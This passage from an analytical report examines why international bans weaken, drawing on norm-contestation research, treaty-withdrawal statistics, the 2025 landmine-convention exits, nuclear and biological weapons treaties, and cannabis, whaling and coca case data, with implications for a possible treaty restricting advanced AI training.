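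Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of a harmless dispute is the responsibility to protect, which governments endorsed at a UN summit in 2005. It requires each state to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and other states to step in if it fails. When Myanmar's military government refused foreign help after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the principle. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute clarified that the principle does not normally cover natural disasters. In 2009 the vast majority of the UN General Assembly declined to renegotiate it. They concede that governments apply the principle inconsistently, so a norm can be robust by their standard and still protect few people.

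Whaling is their example of a harmful dispute. Early disagreements were mostly about how to apply the whaling ban. Governments argued, for instance, about Japan's research permits and about whether the Makah, an indigenous people in the United States, could hunt whales again after a 70-year gap. From the mid-1990s, the whaling states increasingly attacked the ban itself. Several Caribbean and African governments joined them, defending a right to use natural resources for food.

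Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give two reasons for the shift. First, threats of sanctions and campaigners' attacks on whaling ships turned a minor industry into a matter of principle. Second, the Commission had no body to settle disputed interpretations, and neither side could win the votes to change the rules. Yet catches stayed small, so the spiral of disobedience that Panke and Petersohn described did not occur.

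The order of events is a problem for this account. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, before the shift that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann date to the mid-1990s. Governments may attack a norm's validity because they have already decided to break it, in which case the attack is more a symptom of the norm's weakness than a cause. A court ruling did not settle the dispute either, since Japan obeyed the International Court of Justice in 2014 but continued to reject the ban.

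### Six norms compared

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, extended the comparison to six cases. They drew up coding schemes to separate disputes over application from disputes over validity, and then examined how robust each norm proved:

- the ban on torture endured despite the disputes;
- the responsibility to protect stayed fairly robust while its meaning changed;
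- the whaling moratorium weakened internationally;
- the duty to prosecute international crimes, which the International Criminal Court enforces, lost strength in Africa;
- the norms of privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy vessels, were surprisingly robust;
- disputes over the Atlantic slave trade had a stabilizing effect.

One comparative study of four contemporary and two historical cases concludes that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack the validity of their core claims. Norms stay robust when the dispute is about how to apply them and does not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, challengers began attacking a norm's validity when they thought international institutions were using unfair procedures. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered more.

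The ban on torture is the best evidence that legal institutions can protect a norm. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) follows the ban through four disputes. European human rights bodies ruled against Greece and the United Kingdom in the 1960s and 1970s, and the definition of torture they produced in those cases shaped the 1984 UN convention. The committee that oversees the convention later found Israel and the United States in violation. After disputes with both governments, it issued a general comment in 2008 that reaffirmed the absolute ban. Lesch concludes that these institutions influenced the ban's development more than the powerful states that contested it did.

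His evidence is about what the ban means and does not show that governments tortured fewer people. Similarly, many reformers accept the INCB's reading of what the Single Convention says about cannabis, but the shops that sell it remain open.

### Whether the whaling ban ever took root

Accounts of decline assume that the whaling ban was once strong. Bailey (2008) argues that it never became institutionalized, and gives five reasons:

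- the norm proved unexpectedly ambiguous;
- no community of experts formed to support it;
- it conflicted with other powerful norms;
- the leading anti-whaling states lost prestige relative to the whaling states;
- campaigners failed to win over the public in the main whaling countries and provoked a backlash there.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think the ban did take hold. They say that no state was whaling commercially at the end of the 1980s and that every former whaling state except Norway had approved the ban. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because they count the Soviet Union among the states that withdrew their objections, and Russia still holds the Soviet objection.

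They also acknowledge that American pressure produced much of the compliance, including Japan's. Bailey's account is therefore more convincing for Japan, Norway and Iceland. But Spain and Brazil did come to accept the ban and oppose whaling, and Chile and Peru followed much later.

If Bailey is right about those three countries, the whaling case mainly shows the danger of adopting a ban without persuading the states that would have to give something up. It is poor evidence that states lose faith in bans they once accepted.

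### Power, fairness and precision

The studies disagree most directly about power. Panke and Petersohn find that the challengers' relative strength matters in every institutional setting, while Zimmermann and colleagues find that it mattered only in their historical cases. The torture ban supports the second view, since it survived a challenge from the United States. Panke and Petersohn could reply that the US government disputed what counts as torture but never tried to abolish the ban. The historical cases are also an imperfect guide to how bans erode, because states permitted privateering and the slave trade long before they banned them, and power may matter more for establishing a ban than for weakening one.

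Unfair procedure is a plausible explanation for Japan's withdrawal, since Japan complained for decades that the Commission had broken its promise to review the moratorium. It explains Canada's legalization of cannabis less well, because Canada's reasons had little to do with how the drug treaty bodies had treated it. Complaints about fairness are also easy to make, and a government that wants to leave a treaty has reason to make them whether or not it believes them.

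The studies also conflict on precision. Bailey, like Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, partly blames the whaling ban's troubles on its vagueness. The ban sets an exact catch limit of zero but leaves the scope of its exemptions unclear. Panke and Petersohn's theory suggests that vagueness can save a norm, because states can reinterpret it instead of abolishing it. Both claims could be true, because a precise rule prevents quarrels while conditions stay the same but is harder to adapt when they change. A treaty that set a fixed limit on the computation used to train AI models would be precise, and the technology around it would change quickly. Panke and Petersohn's theory predicts that such a norm would disappear if strong states turned against it.

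### Coca and cannabis as a worked exercise

The cases in these studies come from security, human rights and whaling, and none described here concerns drugs. The table applies the researchers' tests to the coca leaf and recreational cannabis. Its entries are this report's illustrative reading of the two case histories, not findings of the studies, and a careful reader could defend different entries.

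| Test | Coca leaf in Bolivia | Recreational cannabis |
|---|---|---|
| Application or validity? | Validity of the duty to end chewing; Bolivia accepted the rest of the treaty | Validity in Uruguay; application in the American argument for flexibility |
| Is the dispute constant? | Intermittent since 2009 | Continuous since 2012 |
| Do others still call it a violation? | Not within the terms of the reservation | Yes, including the INCB and Russia |
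| Compliance | Better on paper | Worse |
| Strength of the challengers | Low | High |
| Precision of the rule | High | High |
| Result | A narrow exception for one country | A weaker ban on cannabis, with little change for other drugs |

Whether Bolivia contested the norm's application or its validity depends on how the norm is defined. Bolivia attacked its validity if the norm is "end coca chewing", but if the norm is "limit narcotic drugs to medicine and science", Bolivia mostly accepted it and disputed how far it should reach. This supports Percy and Sandholtz's criticism of studying norms in isolation. Lesch and Marxsen's category of legislative contestation, in which challengers try to change a norm's boundaries, fits the case better. They distinguish it from systemic contestation, which attacks the foundations of the international order.

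Panke and Petersohn's theory only partly fits the coca and cannabis cases. It correctly suggests that Bolivia would negotiate, since the coca rule belongs to a treaty regime. But the governments that legalized cannabis belonged to the same regime and broke its cannabis rule without renegotiating it. The theory also implies that Bolivia should have lost, since much stronger states opposed it. Bolivia failed to get its amendment but won its reservation against much the same opponents, so relative strength seems to depend heavily on the voting rule.

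Panke and Petersohn's prediction for cannabis depends on whether the norm's surroundings have changed. If shifting public opinion counts as a change, a precise rule with strong challengers should have died, but Article 4(c) remains in force. If the surroundings count as stable because the treaty and its institutions are stable, cannabis fits neither of the combinations they single out.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test gives the more sensible result that the cannabis ban is weakening while the rest of the drug regime holds. But the growth of licensed shops already shows this, so the test adds little here.

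### Weaknesses of the method

Percy and Sandholtz cover four norms and *International Norm Disputes* covers six, but torture appears in both, so together they cover only nine. Panke and Petersohn's theory has four factors: the institutional setting, relative strength, precision and stability. Even if each factor had only two possible values, six cases couldn't cover all 16 combinations. Studies of this size can show how a norm weakened in a particular case, but they can't reliably separate the effect of one factor from the others.

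The choice of cases also limits what these studies can show. The researchers mostly chose norms because someone had contested them or declared them dead, so their samples leave out norms that nobody attacks and norms that lapsed too quietly for anyone to write about. The samples therefore can't be used to estimate what share of bans erode or how long a typical ban lasts. The bias somewhat strengthens Percy and Sandholtz's case, because norms alleged to have died are the hardest test for a theory of resilience. Their finding that all four norms survived would be strong support for that theory if they had defined survival more strictly.

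Scholars also disagree on how to measure a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* acknowledges that assessments vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions. For example, a 2009 article concluded that the norm against torture was dead or dying, while Lesch cites later work, including Percy and Sandholtz's, as arguing that it grew stronger. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, propose measuring the breadth of a norm's support by the beliefs, rhetoric and actions of states and non-state actors. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, classifies disputes by whether states end up agreeing on the justification for an action, on the action itself, or on both.

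Larger samples would help. *Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research* recommends using event history analysis, a statistical method for studying when events happen, to choose cases for closer study. Researchers have found it especially useful for studying how norms spread. To study decline this way, they would first have to agree on what counts as weakening, then compile a list of bans, including uncontroversial ones, with the date each began to weaken, if it did.

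## Counts of treaty withdrawals

Counts of treaty exits avoid the main bias in those comparisons, because they also cover treaties that nobody disputes.

### How often states leave

Between 1945 and 2004, governments gave notice of 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, compared with 32,021 ratifications. The rate of withdrawal relative to the stock of ratifications held steady or fell slightly over that period. Older treaties were more likely to lose members. States had left about 14% of the treaties concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, compared with 3.5% of all those concluded since 1945.

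Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* compiles a larger set of UN records, with 2,579 treaties, 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals from 1945 to 2010. It counts fewer withdrawals than the earlier count, probably because researchers use different rules about which treaties and notices to include. Only 572 of these withdrawals, equal to less than 1% of ratifications, were unilateral, meaning that one state left while others remained bound. The others include coordinated departures, which reveal little about erosion.

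Schmidt focuses on 222 initial unilateral exits, to avoid counting states that followed another state out of a treaty. These exits are unevenly spread across subjects. Some treaties belong to more than one category, so the rows do not add up to the total.

| Subject of treaty | Treaties | Initial exits | Exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19 |
| Economic | 1,049 | 121 | 12 |
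| Environmental | 454 | 39 | 9 |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4 |
| All treaties | 2,579 | 222 | 9 |

States seem to leave security treaties less often than other treaties, which is mildly encouraging for an AI ban that governments regard as a security matter. But nine exits are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the data end before the recent withdrawals from weapons bans.

The other main dataset covers international organizations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) summarizes a project that searched news archives and then organizations' own records for every exit since 1914. The project found 488 exits across 534 organizations. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the organization forced the state out. The other 387 were withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year worldwide.

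Counts of treaty withdrawals show no upward trend. Governments threaten to leave much more often than they do, and by some calculations about 90% of threats are not carried out. About half of the states that withdraw later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1980s, came back in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It has since announced that it will leave a third time at the end of 2026.

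Rejoining an AI ban would repair it less well than rejoining UNESCO repairs that organization, because a state could train a forbidden system while outside the ban and keep it after returning.

The finding that exits are not increasing is also limited, because the count stops in 2022. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful of them are among the 66.

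### What predicts an exit

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to bargain. A dissatisfied state first uses its votes, money and diplomacy to change an organization, and threatens to leave when those fail. Their statistical tests and case studies point to two main predictors:

- the state's preferred policies have moved away from those of other members;
- its power is declining relative to theirs, so its bargaining position will only get worse.

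A rising state, by contrast, does better to wait and renegotiate later. Japan's departure from the whaling commission fits the first predictor well, and Bolivia's departure from the drug treaty fits the idea of leaving to bargain.

Populism and nationalism are poor predictors of withdrawal. They have contributed to particular exits, but many nationalist governments never leave anything. States also don't leave organizations with strong enforcement powers more often than they leave weak ones. If that holds for treaties, negotiators need not assume that inspections and penalties would drive members out of an AI ban. The comparison may be misleading, though, because the governments most hostile to strong enforcement may never have joined the strict organizations.

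It is also unclear how far these results apply to bans, because the dataset covers only bodies with a secretariat, regular meetings and at least three member states. It excludes treaties without their own organization.

Leaving a treaty harms later cooperation with the departing country, but Schmidt's estimate of the harm is modest. He compared how often states joined treaties with the departing country before and after its exit, using similar states outside the abandoned treaty as a control group. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties than the control group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that is about 339 ratifications instead of 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, which suggests that governments react more to being let down themselves than to a general reputation for unreliability. Exits from security and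 economic treaties also damaged cooperation on other subjects.

A loss of that size would hardly deter a government that believed advanced AI would give it a decisive advantage. Sanctions or military threats might, but Schmidt's estimate covers only treaty-making.

### Whether one exit leads to others

Schmidt cites a 2019 article by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas for the finding that one state's exit makes others more likely, while their 2026 brief concludes that one exit does not usually prompt more. These findings are compatible because exits are so rare that an earlier one could double the chance of another, and most exits would still not be followed by another.

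The brief makes an exception for powerful states. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states had also left by 2017: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia. When a large contributor leaves, the remaining members get less for their money and have more trouble acting together.

States may also leave around the same time because they share a grievance, which is how von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret the exits from the whaling commission. The Netherlands left in 1959 in a dispute over quotas, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and was back by 1977. Canada, Iceland and Japan left years apart after the moratorium, and none of them was following a leader.

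Wars and breakdowns in relations between states produce the largest clusters of withdrawals. Withdrawals peaked between 1935 and 1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and again between 1949 and 1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several UN agencies. An AI ban would be most vulnerable to withdrawals at similar times, when governments also have the strongest military reasons to want the technology.

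### Exit clauses and notice periods

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% of the agreements in her random sample of UN-registered treaties had withdrawal provisions, which set out how a state can leave. Only 19% had an escape clause, which lets a state suspend a duty temporarily without leaving.

Notice periods vary widely. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016) reports that more than half of Koremenos's sample departs from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) examined notice periods in 86 agreements. According to Finke, a four-month period falls at the 28th percentile of that group, so most of the agreements require longer notice.

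The argument for a long notice period is that it discourages free-riding, in which a state benefits from the other members' restraint and then leaves when it wants to break the rule. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) takes this argument from Koremenos and Nau. It adds that a right to leave works as insurance, because states join more readily if they know they can get out when others leave or conditions change. A waiting period also protects them from a partner's sudden exit.

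An exit clause that is too easy to use encourages opportunistic withdrawal, while one that is too strict may keep states from joining or lead them to break the treaty. Omitting the clause has not reliably prevented withdrawal. Indonesia announced its withdrawal from the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and resumed its seat the next year. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, whose constitution also has no exit clause, and returned within a few years.

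### The withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munitions conventions

Before 2025, almost no state had withdrawn from a weapons ban. The landmine convention of 1997, which more than 160 states had joined, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The cluster munitions convention of 2008, which had just over 110 parties, does the same for weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Russia, China and the United States never joined either.

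Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its parliament approved the withdrawal in July 2024, the government gave notice that September, and it took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Lithuania needed every available means to deter Russia, which was using cluster munitions in Ukraine.

Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine convention. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed freedom to choose new weapons. They also promised to keep observing humanitarian law. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it would leave too. All five parliaments approved, and the withdrawals took effect six months after each state gave notice.

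| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

If a withdrawing state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound by the convention until the conflict is over. This rule did not delay the five states that left, because none of them was at war. Ukraine was, so it could not have left until its war ended. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation, although the text does not provide for suspension.

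These withdrawals more likely had a shared cause than spread from Lithuania's first exit. Four of the governments announced their position together, and all five border Russia or Belarus. Norway also borders Russia but stayed. Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention could not have prompted the other four to leave that treaty, because none of them had ever joined it.

The five states do not fit the general predictors especially well. Their policy shifted because the threat from a country not bound by the treaty had changed sharply, and they weren't leaving to bargain for a better convention.

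### The nuclear and biological treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975. Each has close to 190 parties. North Korea is the only state to have left the NPT, and no state has left the Biological Weapons Convention.

In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, then announced in January 2003 that it was leaving at once. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. The legal dispute did little to restrain North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

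Both treaties let a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, while the landmine convention requires six months' notice. Their exit clauses therefore do not explain why these two treaties have retained their members better than the landmine convention has.

Membership is a better explanation. Russia, China and the United States all belong to the nuclear and biological treaties, so a nervous government that left would escape a rule that still formally bound its main rivals. The NPT does leave some states exposed, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and it allows five powers to keep nuclear weapons. But many of the most exposed non-nuclear states have an ally with nuclear weapons. Finland and Poland had no ally whose landmines could protect their borders in the same way.

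The weapons also differ in military value. Mines are cheap and help a small army slow a large one. Armies generally see less use for germs, which spread unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own side. Leaving the NPT is also much more dangerous than leaving the landmine convention, because it signals an intention to build nuclear weapons and may bring sanctions or an attack.

Another, less reassuring reason that no state has withdrawn from the biological treaty is that it has no inspection system, so a government that wants the weapons can stay in and cheat in secret. The Soviet Union helped to create the treaty and then violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Withdrawing would have gained it nothing and drawn attention to the programme.

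An AI ban would probably share features of both groups. Advanced AI would be militarily useful, as mines are, so members would have a reason to leave. A ban that omitted a capable rival would also repeat the landmine convention's main weakness. If every capable state joined but inspections were poor, secret violations would be a greater danger than withdrawal.

### The chance of at least one exit

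Suppose that each of a treaty's N parties has the same chance p of leaving in any year, and that each decides independently. The chance that one party stays for a year is 1 − p. The chance that all of them stay for T years is (1 − p)^(NT), so the chance of at least one exit is:

1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

Schmidt's data, which contain 572 unilateral exits and 74,255 ratifications, give a rough value for p. If we assume that ratifications had been in force for 25 years on average, there was about one unilateral exit per 3,200 years of membership, so p is about 0.0003. The table applies this value to the 186 parties of the drug treaty and to the 33 countries that Finke assumes would sign an AI agreement (the NATO members and China).

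| Parties | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 9% | 22% | 39% |
| 186 | 43% | 75% | 94% |

Even if each party has only a tiny chance of withdrawing each year, a large treaty will probably lose at least one party within a generation. If the assumed average time in force were half as long, that yearly chance, p, would double, and the chance of at least one withdrawal among 186 parties over 25 years would rise from 75% to 94%.

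Added up across all parties, years of membership come to very roughly 8,700 for the NPT, 7,100 for the biological convention and 4,000 for the landmine convention. At the same average rate, the NPT would have had about 2.6 exits but has had one, the biological convention about 2.1 but has had none, and the landmine convention about 1.2 but has had five. A treaty like the biological convention would have about a 12% chance of no exits by luck alone, so the convention's lack of exits is weaker evidence of special strength than it seems.

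Five withdrawals from the landmine ban are much harder to attribute to chance. If states decided independently, the probability of five or more would be under 1%, and all five gave notice within eight weeks. Their decisions are not independent because the same war or technical breakthrough can tempt many governments at once, and one departure can change the value of membership for the others. Shared shocks tend to produce long quiet periods followed by several withdrawals together. A ban's record in its first peaceful decades is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare in a crisis.

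The formula also treats every party alike, although Luxembourg leaving an AI ban would change hardly anything, while if the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to remain. If only those two matter, the chance that at least one leaves within 25 years is 1.5% at the average rate, but 64% if strong temptation raises each one's yearly chance of leaving to 2%. Counts of past exits cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because the average comes mostly from ordinary states leaving ordinary treaties.

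Research on international organizations supports the distinction between who leaves and how many leave, though the effect depends on the type of member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally cause an organization's death. In a later brief, they report that the departure of founding members raises that risk, while the departure of an economically powerful state can even help an organization survive, because the remaining members agree more. But a ban can fail even if its organization survives. The whaling commission survived Japan's exit, although its rules no longer limit Japan's catch. An AI treaty could likewise keep its secretariat and most of its members while the one state that mattered trained advanced AI without restriction.

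Finally, these counts miss states that openly stop complying with a treaty but never file a notice of withdrawal. Schmidt warns that the UN's records do not show these "de facto exits". Canada and Uruguay therefore appear in no tally of withdrawals, while Bolivia counts as an exit even though it later rejoined.

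## Polls and market figures: did opinion and money drive the change?

Counts of withdrawals don't show why a particular government acted. A common explanation is that the forbidden business becomes too profitable to resist, or that the public stops disapproving of it. If so, money or opinion should have shifted before the law did, and bans should be weakest where the shift was largest. Cannabis fits the opinion explanation fairly well, but whaling fits neither, and cocaine is a serious problem for the money explanation.

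### American opinion on cannabis

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1969 whether marijuana use should be legal. These selected results come from Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (2026).

| Year | Legal | Illegal |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 12% | 84% |
| 1977 | 28% | 66% |
| 1985 | 23% | 73% |
| 1995 | 25% | 73% |
| 2000 | 31% | 64% |
| 2009 | 44% | 54% |
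| 2012 | 48% | 50% |
| 2013 | 58% | 39% |
| 2014 | 51% | 47% |
| 2018 | 66% | 32% |
| 2023 | 70% | 29% |
| 2025 | 64% | 33% |

Support for legalizing cannabis more than doubled between 1969 and 1977, then stagnated for about twenty years. *Public Opinion and America's Experimentation with Cannabis Reform* (Hudak and Stenglein, 2019) notes that most polls still found the public almost evenly split before Colorado and Washington voted in 2012. Further growth was not guaranteed, although many people expected it as younger generations replaced older ones. A change of a few points in one poll also means little, since measured support rose ten points between 2012 and 2013 and fell seven the next year.

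The recent fall in support is better established, because several pollsters have found it among Republicans. Gallup's *Americans Much More Positive About Progress on Drugs* attributes the drop in overall support, now 64%, to Republicans, whose support fell 13 points in a year. Support hardly moved among Democrats (85%) and independents (66%). Good Authority's *Republicans are turning against legal marijuana* (2026) reports similar reversals in other polls. In YouGov's surveys, Republican support rose from 28% in 2015 to 46% in 2022, then fell to 35% by April 2026. Civiqs recorded a fall from 48% to 39% between 2022 and 2026, with the steepest decline among Republicans under 35. In that group, supporters outnumbered opponents by 35 points in 2022 but by only two points at the low in early 2026.

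Nobody has a firm explanation for the decline. Republican support for same-sex marriage followed almost the same path, from 28% in 2010 to 55% in 2022 and 41% in 2025, which suggests a broader change in the party rather than a reaction to cannabis shops. Marijuana use has not fallen along with support for legalization. Brenan (2026), in *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, reports that 17% of Americans smoke marijuana, which ties the record.

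Gallup's question also doesn't separate medical from recreational use, which the drug treaty treats differently. When Pew asked about the two separately in January 2026, 55% wanted both to be legal, 33% only medical use, and 11% neither. The 33% favour roughly what the Single Convention already allows, so the share of Americans who want what the treaty forbids is closer to 55% than to Gallup's 64%. That share has been fairly steady since 2019.

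### Whether opinion or the law moved first

Support for legal cannabis in the United States rose 17 points between 2000 and 2012, before any state licensed recreational sales. Voters in Colorado and Washington then approved legalization with about 55% and 56% of the vote, so opinion clearly moved before the law there. But California had legalized medical cannabis in 1996, when only about a quarter of Americans wanted the drug to be legal generally. Medical laws may have helped make cannabis respectable, and so contributed to the rise in support that later produced recreational legalization.

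Studies of what happened after 2012 give mixed answers. In Washington State, support for legalization grew from 64% in January 2014 to 77.9% in April 2016, according to High Times' summary of surveys by the researchers Subbaraman and Kerr. National opinion was also moving. Gallup's figure rose nine points from October 2014 to October 2016, but did not change from October 2013 to October 2015. It is therefore hard to say how much of Washington's 14-point rise had a local cause, such as residents' experience of the law.

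A study of college students had a better design, because it followed the same people over time, both in a state that legalized cannabis and in one that did not. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin tracked 338 students at large public universities in Washington and Wisconsin. The students' attitudes, their intentions to use cannabis and the share who had ever tried it did not change significantly more in Washington than in Wisconsin, according to NORML's *Study* (2020). But among students who had already tried cannabis, recent use rose faster in Washington. NORML campaigns for legal cannabis, so it had some interest in a finding that legalization changes little. The sample is also small, and students may have had less room than their parents to become more tolerant.

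In The Conversation's *Why do so many Americans now support legalizing marijuana*, other researchers compared several possible causes of the national shift and concluded that the media probably had the greatest influence. Changes in cannabis use explained little. Most Americans became more liberal during their own lifetimes, so the shift did not depend mainly on older opponents dying. Legalization in one state also did not change attitudes in neighbouring states. The evidence about the media came partly from searching New York Times archives, and it cannot rule out that editors were following their readers' opinions.

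Australia is the most likely case of law and opinion moving together. Support for medical cannabis there stayed at about 69% from 2004 to 2013 and rose only in the 2016 survey, the year governments legalized access, according to *Personal Correlates of Support for Medical and Recreational Cannabis Legalization in Australia*. Most Australians still opposed recreational use. If the medical law increased support for medical use, the effect did not extend to recreational use, which the treaty bans.

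Public opinion probably led the law in Canada, where Justin Trudeau's Liberals promised legalization before they won the 2015 election. In Uruguay, politicians acted first. Most Uruguayans reportedly opposed the bill in 2013, but the government had a secure majority in parliament and could pass it anyway.

Public support alone is also not enough to end a ban. According to Good Authority, majorities in every state supported legalizing cannabis in 2022, yet 26 states still do not allow recreational use. Federal law still bans the recreational trade 13 years after Gallup began finding a national majority against prohibition. Public opinion seems to matter most when voters can decide the question themselves. Voters approved legalization in 15 of the 24 states that permit recreational use, and legislatures passed it in the other nine.

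Residents of states that have legalized recreational cannabis seem content to keep it legal, though many want stricter rules. Pew found that in these states, 47% of adults think the law is about right, 25% think it is not strict enough and 7% think it is too strict. In states that prohibit the drug entirely, 40% think the law is too strict and 22% think it is about right. Some of this gap must have existed before legalization, because the states most tolerant of cannabis were the most likely to legalize it.

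### Cannabis money before and after legalization

Before 2012 no company could lawfully sell recreational cannabis in the United States, so there was no legal recreational industry to lobby for it. Advocacy groups and rich individuals, notably the insurance executive Peter Lewis, paid for most of the first campaigns. Some people in Washington State's medical cannabis business opposed the initiative there. An AI ban would be different because a large legal AI industry already exists.

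Canadians spent an estimated C$5.7 billion on cannabis in 2017, the year before legalization, and most of it went to illegal dealers. Those dealers had no reason to campaign for licensed competitors and could hardly have lobbied openly anyway. Legal sales took about five years to approach the 2017 figure. Much of the business that legalization "created" therefore already existed, and legalization changed who could earn money from it and defend it in public.

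Investors have since funded legalization campaigns more directly, with poor results. In 2015 a group of them financed an Ohio initiative that would have reserved commercial growing for sites they controlled, and almost two-thirds of voters rejected it. Ohio voters approved a different proposal in 2023. In 2024 Trulieve, a cannabis company, put more than $140 million into a Florida initiative, which won about 56% of the vote but failed because Florida requires 60%.

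Tax revenue is a more plausible motive for politicians, but the sums are modest. Annual legal sales in Colorado, including medical sales, grew from about $0.7 billion in 2014 to about $2.2 billion in 2021, then fell to around $1.5 billion in 2023. At the peak, the state collected a little over $400 million in cannabis taxes, roughly 1% of its budget. Voters may still care about the wider economy. In a 2024 Pew survey, 52% of Americans said legal recreational cannabis is good for local economies and 17% said it is bad. However, more said it makes communities less safe (34%) than safer (21%).

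Money probably matters more once a market is open, because some of the money that defends legalization comes from the industry it created. Brookings (2016) predicted that many interest groups would try to shape state cannabis regulation, though it considered incoherent rules a bigger danger than control by one powerful industry. Trachtman (2022) argues in *State Policy and National Representation* that a state law can change the interest-group pressure on national politicians. A member of Congress from Colorado, for example, now represents a licensed recreational cannabis industry, whereas in 2011 the state licensed only medical cannabis businesses.

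Yet the main repeal group supplied over half of the money spent on the Massachusetts repeal vote of November 2026, so the industry did not outspend its critics. Everyone else, including the companies that stood to lose their business, spent at most about $2.8 million in total. That is less than 0.2% of a year's sales in the state's legal market, which is worth about $1.65 billion a year by the industry's own estimate, according to High Times' *The Midterms Were Very Good for Legal Weed*.

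The repeal campaigners answer that legalization also lost many votes before it won any. But High Times points out that every early defeat on their list did better than repeal's 24.4%, including an Oregon measure that got 26% in 1986. Most of the public opposed legalization at the time, as most oppose repeal now.

Voters' reluctance to undo an existing law may explain part of the result. Smith (2026) reports in *Mass. just tackled 9 ballot questions* that Massachusetts voters also chose to keep the state's gun law on the same day. They did not vote no on everything, though. LeMoult and Turken (2026) report in *Recreational cannabis to stay legal* that voters approved an expansion of the public records law.

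### Whale meat

Japan left the whaling commission to help an industry that had lost nearly all its customers. In the early 1960s, the Japanese ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat a year, or over two kilograms per person. By the 2010s, they ate a few thousand tonnes a year, or a few dozen grams per person. Low consumption alone does not prove low demand, because the moratorium restricted supply. But most of the decline came before the moratorium, and even the small supply from research hunts was hard to sell. At auctions in 2011 and 2012, the institute that ran those hunts failed to sell about three-quarters of the meat it offered.

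The government made up the difference. It caused a scandal by spending about 2.3 billion yen of the 2011 tsunami recovery budget on whaling. If whalers had caught every whale the 2025 limits allowed, the annual whaling budget of about 5.07 billion yen would have come to about 12 million yen per whale. Some of the money probably pays for surveys and monitoring, so this figure overstates the subsidy to the hunt. Even so, a government trying to make money would have closed the industry.

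Most Japanese people approve of whaling but don't want to eat whale meat. In an April 2014 poll by the Asahi Shimbun newspaper, about 60% supported research whaling and 23% opposed it, but only 14% said they ate whale meat even occasionally. Xu, in *Japan resumes commercial whaling*, cites a December 2018 street survey in which 33% of respondents wanted to eat it. Street surveys are unreliable, and people who want to eat whale may not buy it. Xu attributes the remaining fondness for whale meat largely to older people who ate it in school lunches after the war.

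Public opinion therefore allowed the withdrawal but is unlikely to have caused it. Voters can approve of whaling without giving anything up, and few Japanese voters choose a party because of it. The people who did care strongly, mainly fisheries officials and politicians from whaling districts, were few but well placed to influence policy. Xu adds that officials' promotions and pensions depended on whaling. *After Withdrawal from the IWC* (2019) examines four coastal communities that kept hunting during the moratorium. Together they account for a tiny share of Japan's economy, but the government could satisfy them easily, and hardly anyone in Japan had a strong reason to object.

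### Coca leaf and cocaine

Bolivia's legal coca market supports many farming families but is small beside the cocaine trade. The country's entire leaf crop, legal and illegal, is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to farmers. Bolivia may also produce roughly 300 tonnes of cocaine a year, which would be worth about $6 billion at European wholesale prices, at least ten times as much as the leaf. Most of that value goes to traffickers outside Bolivia. The UN drugs office estimated worldwide retail cocaine sales at around $85 billion in 2009, and production has grown greatly since.

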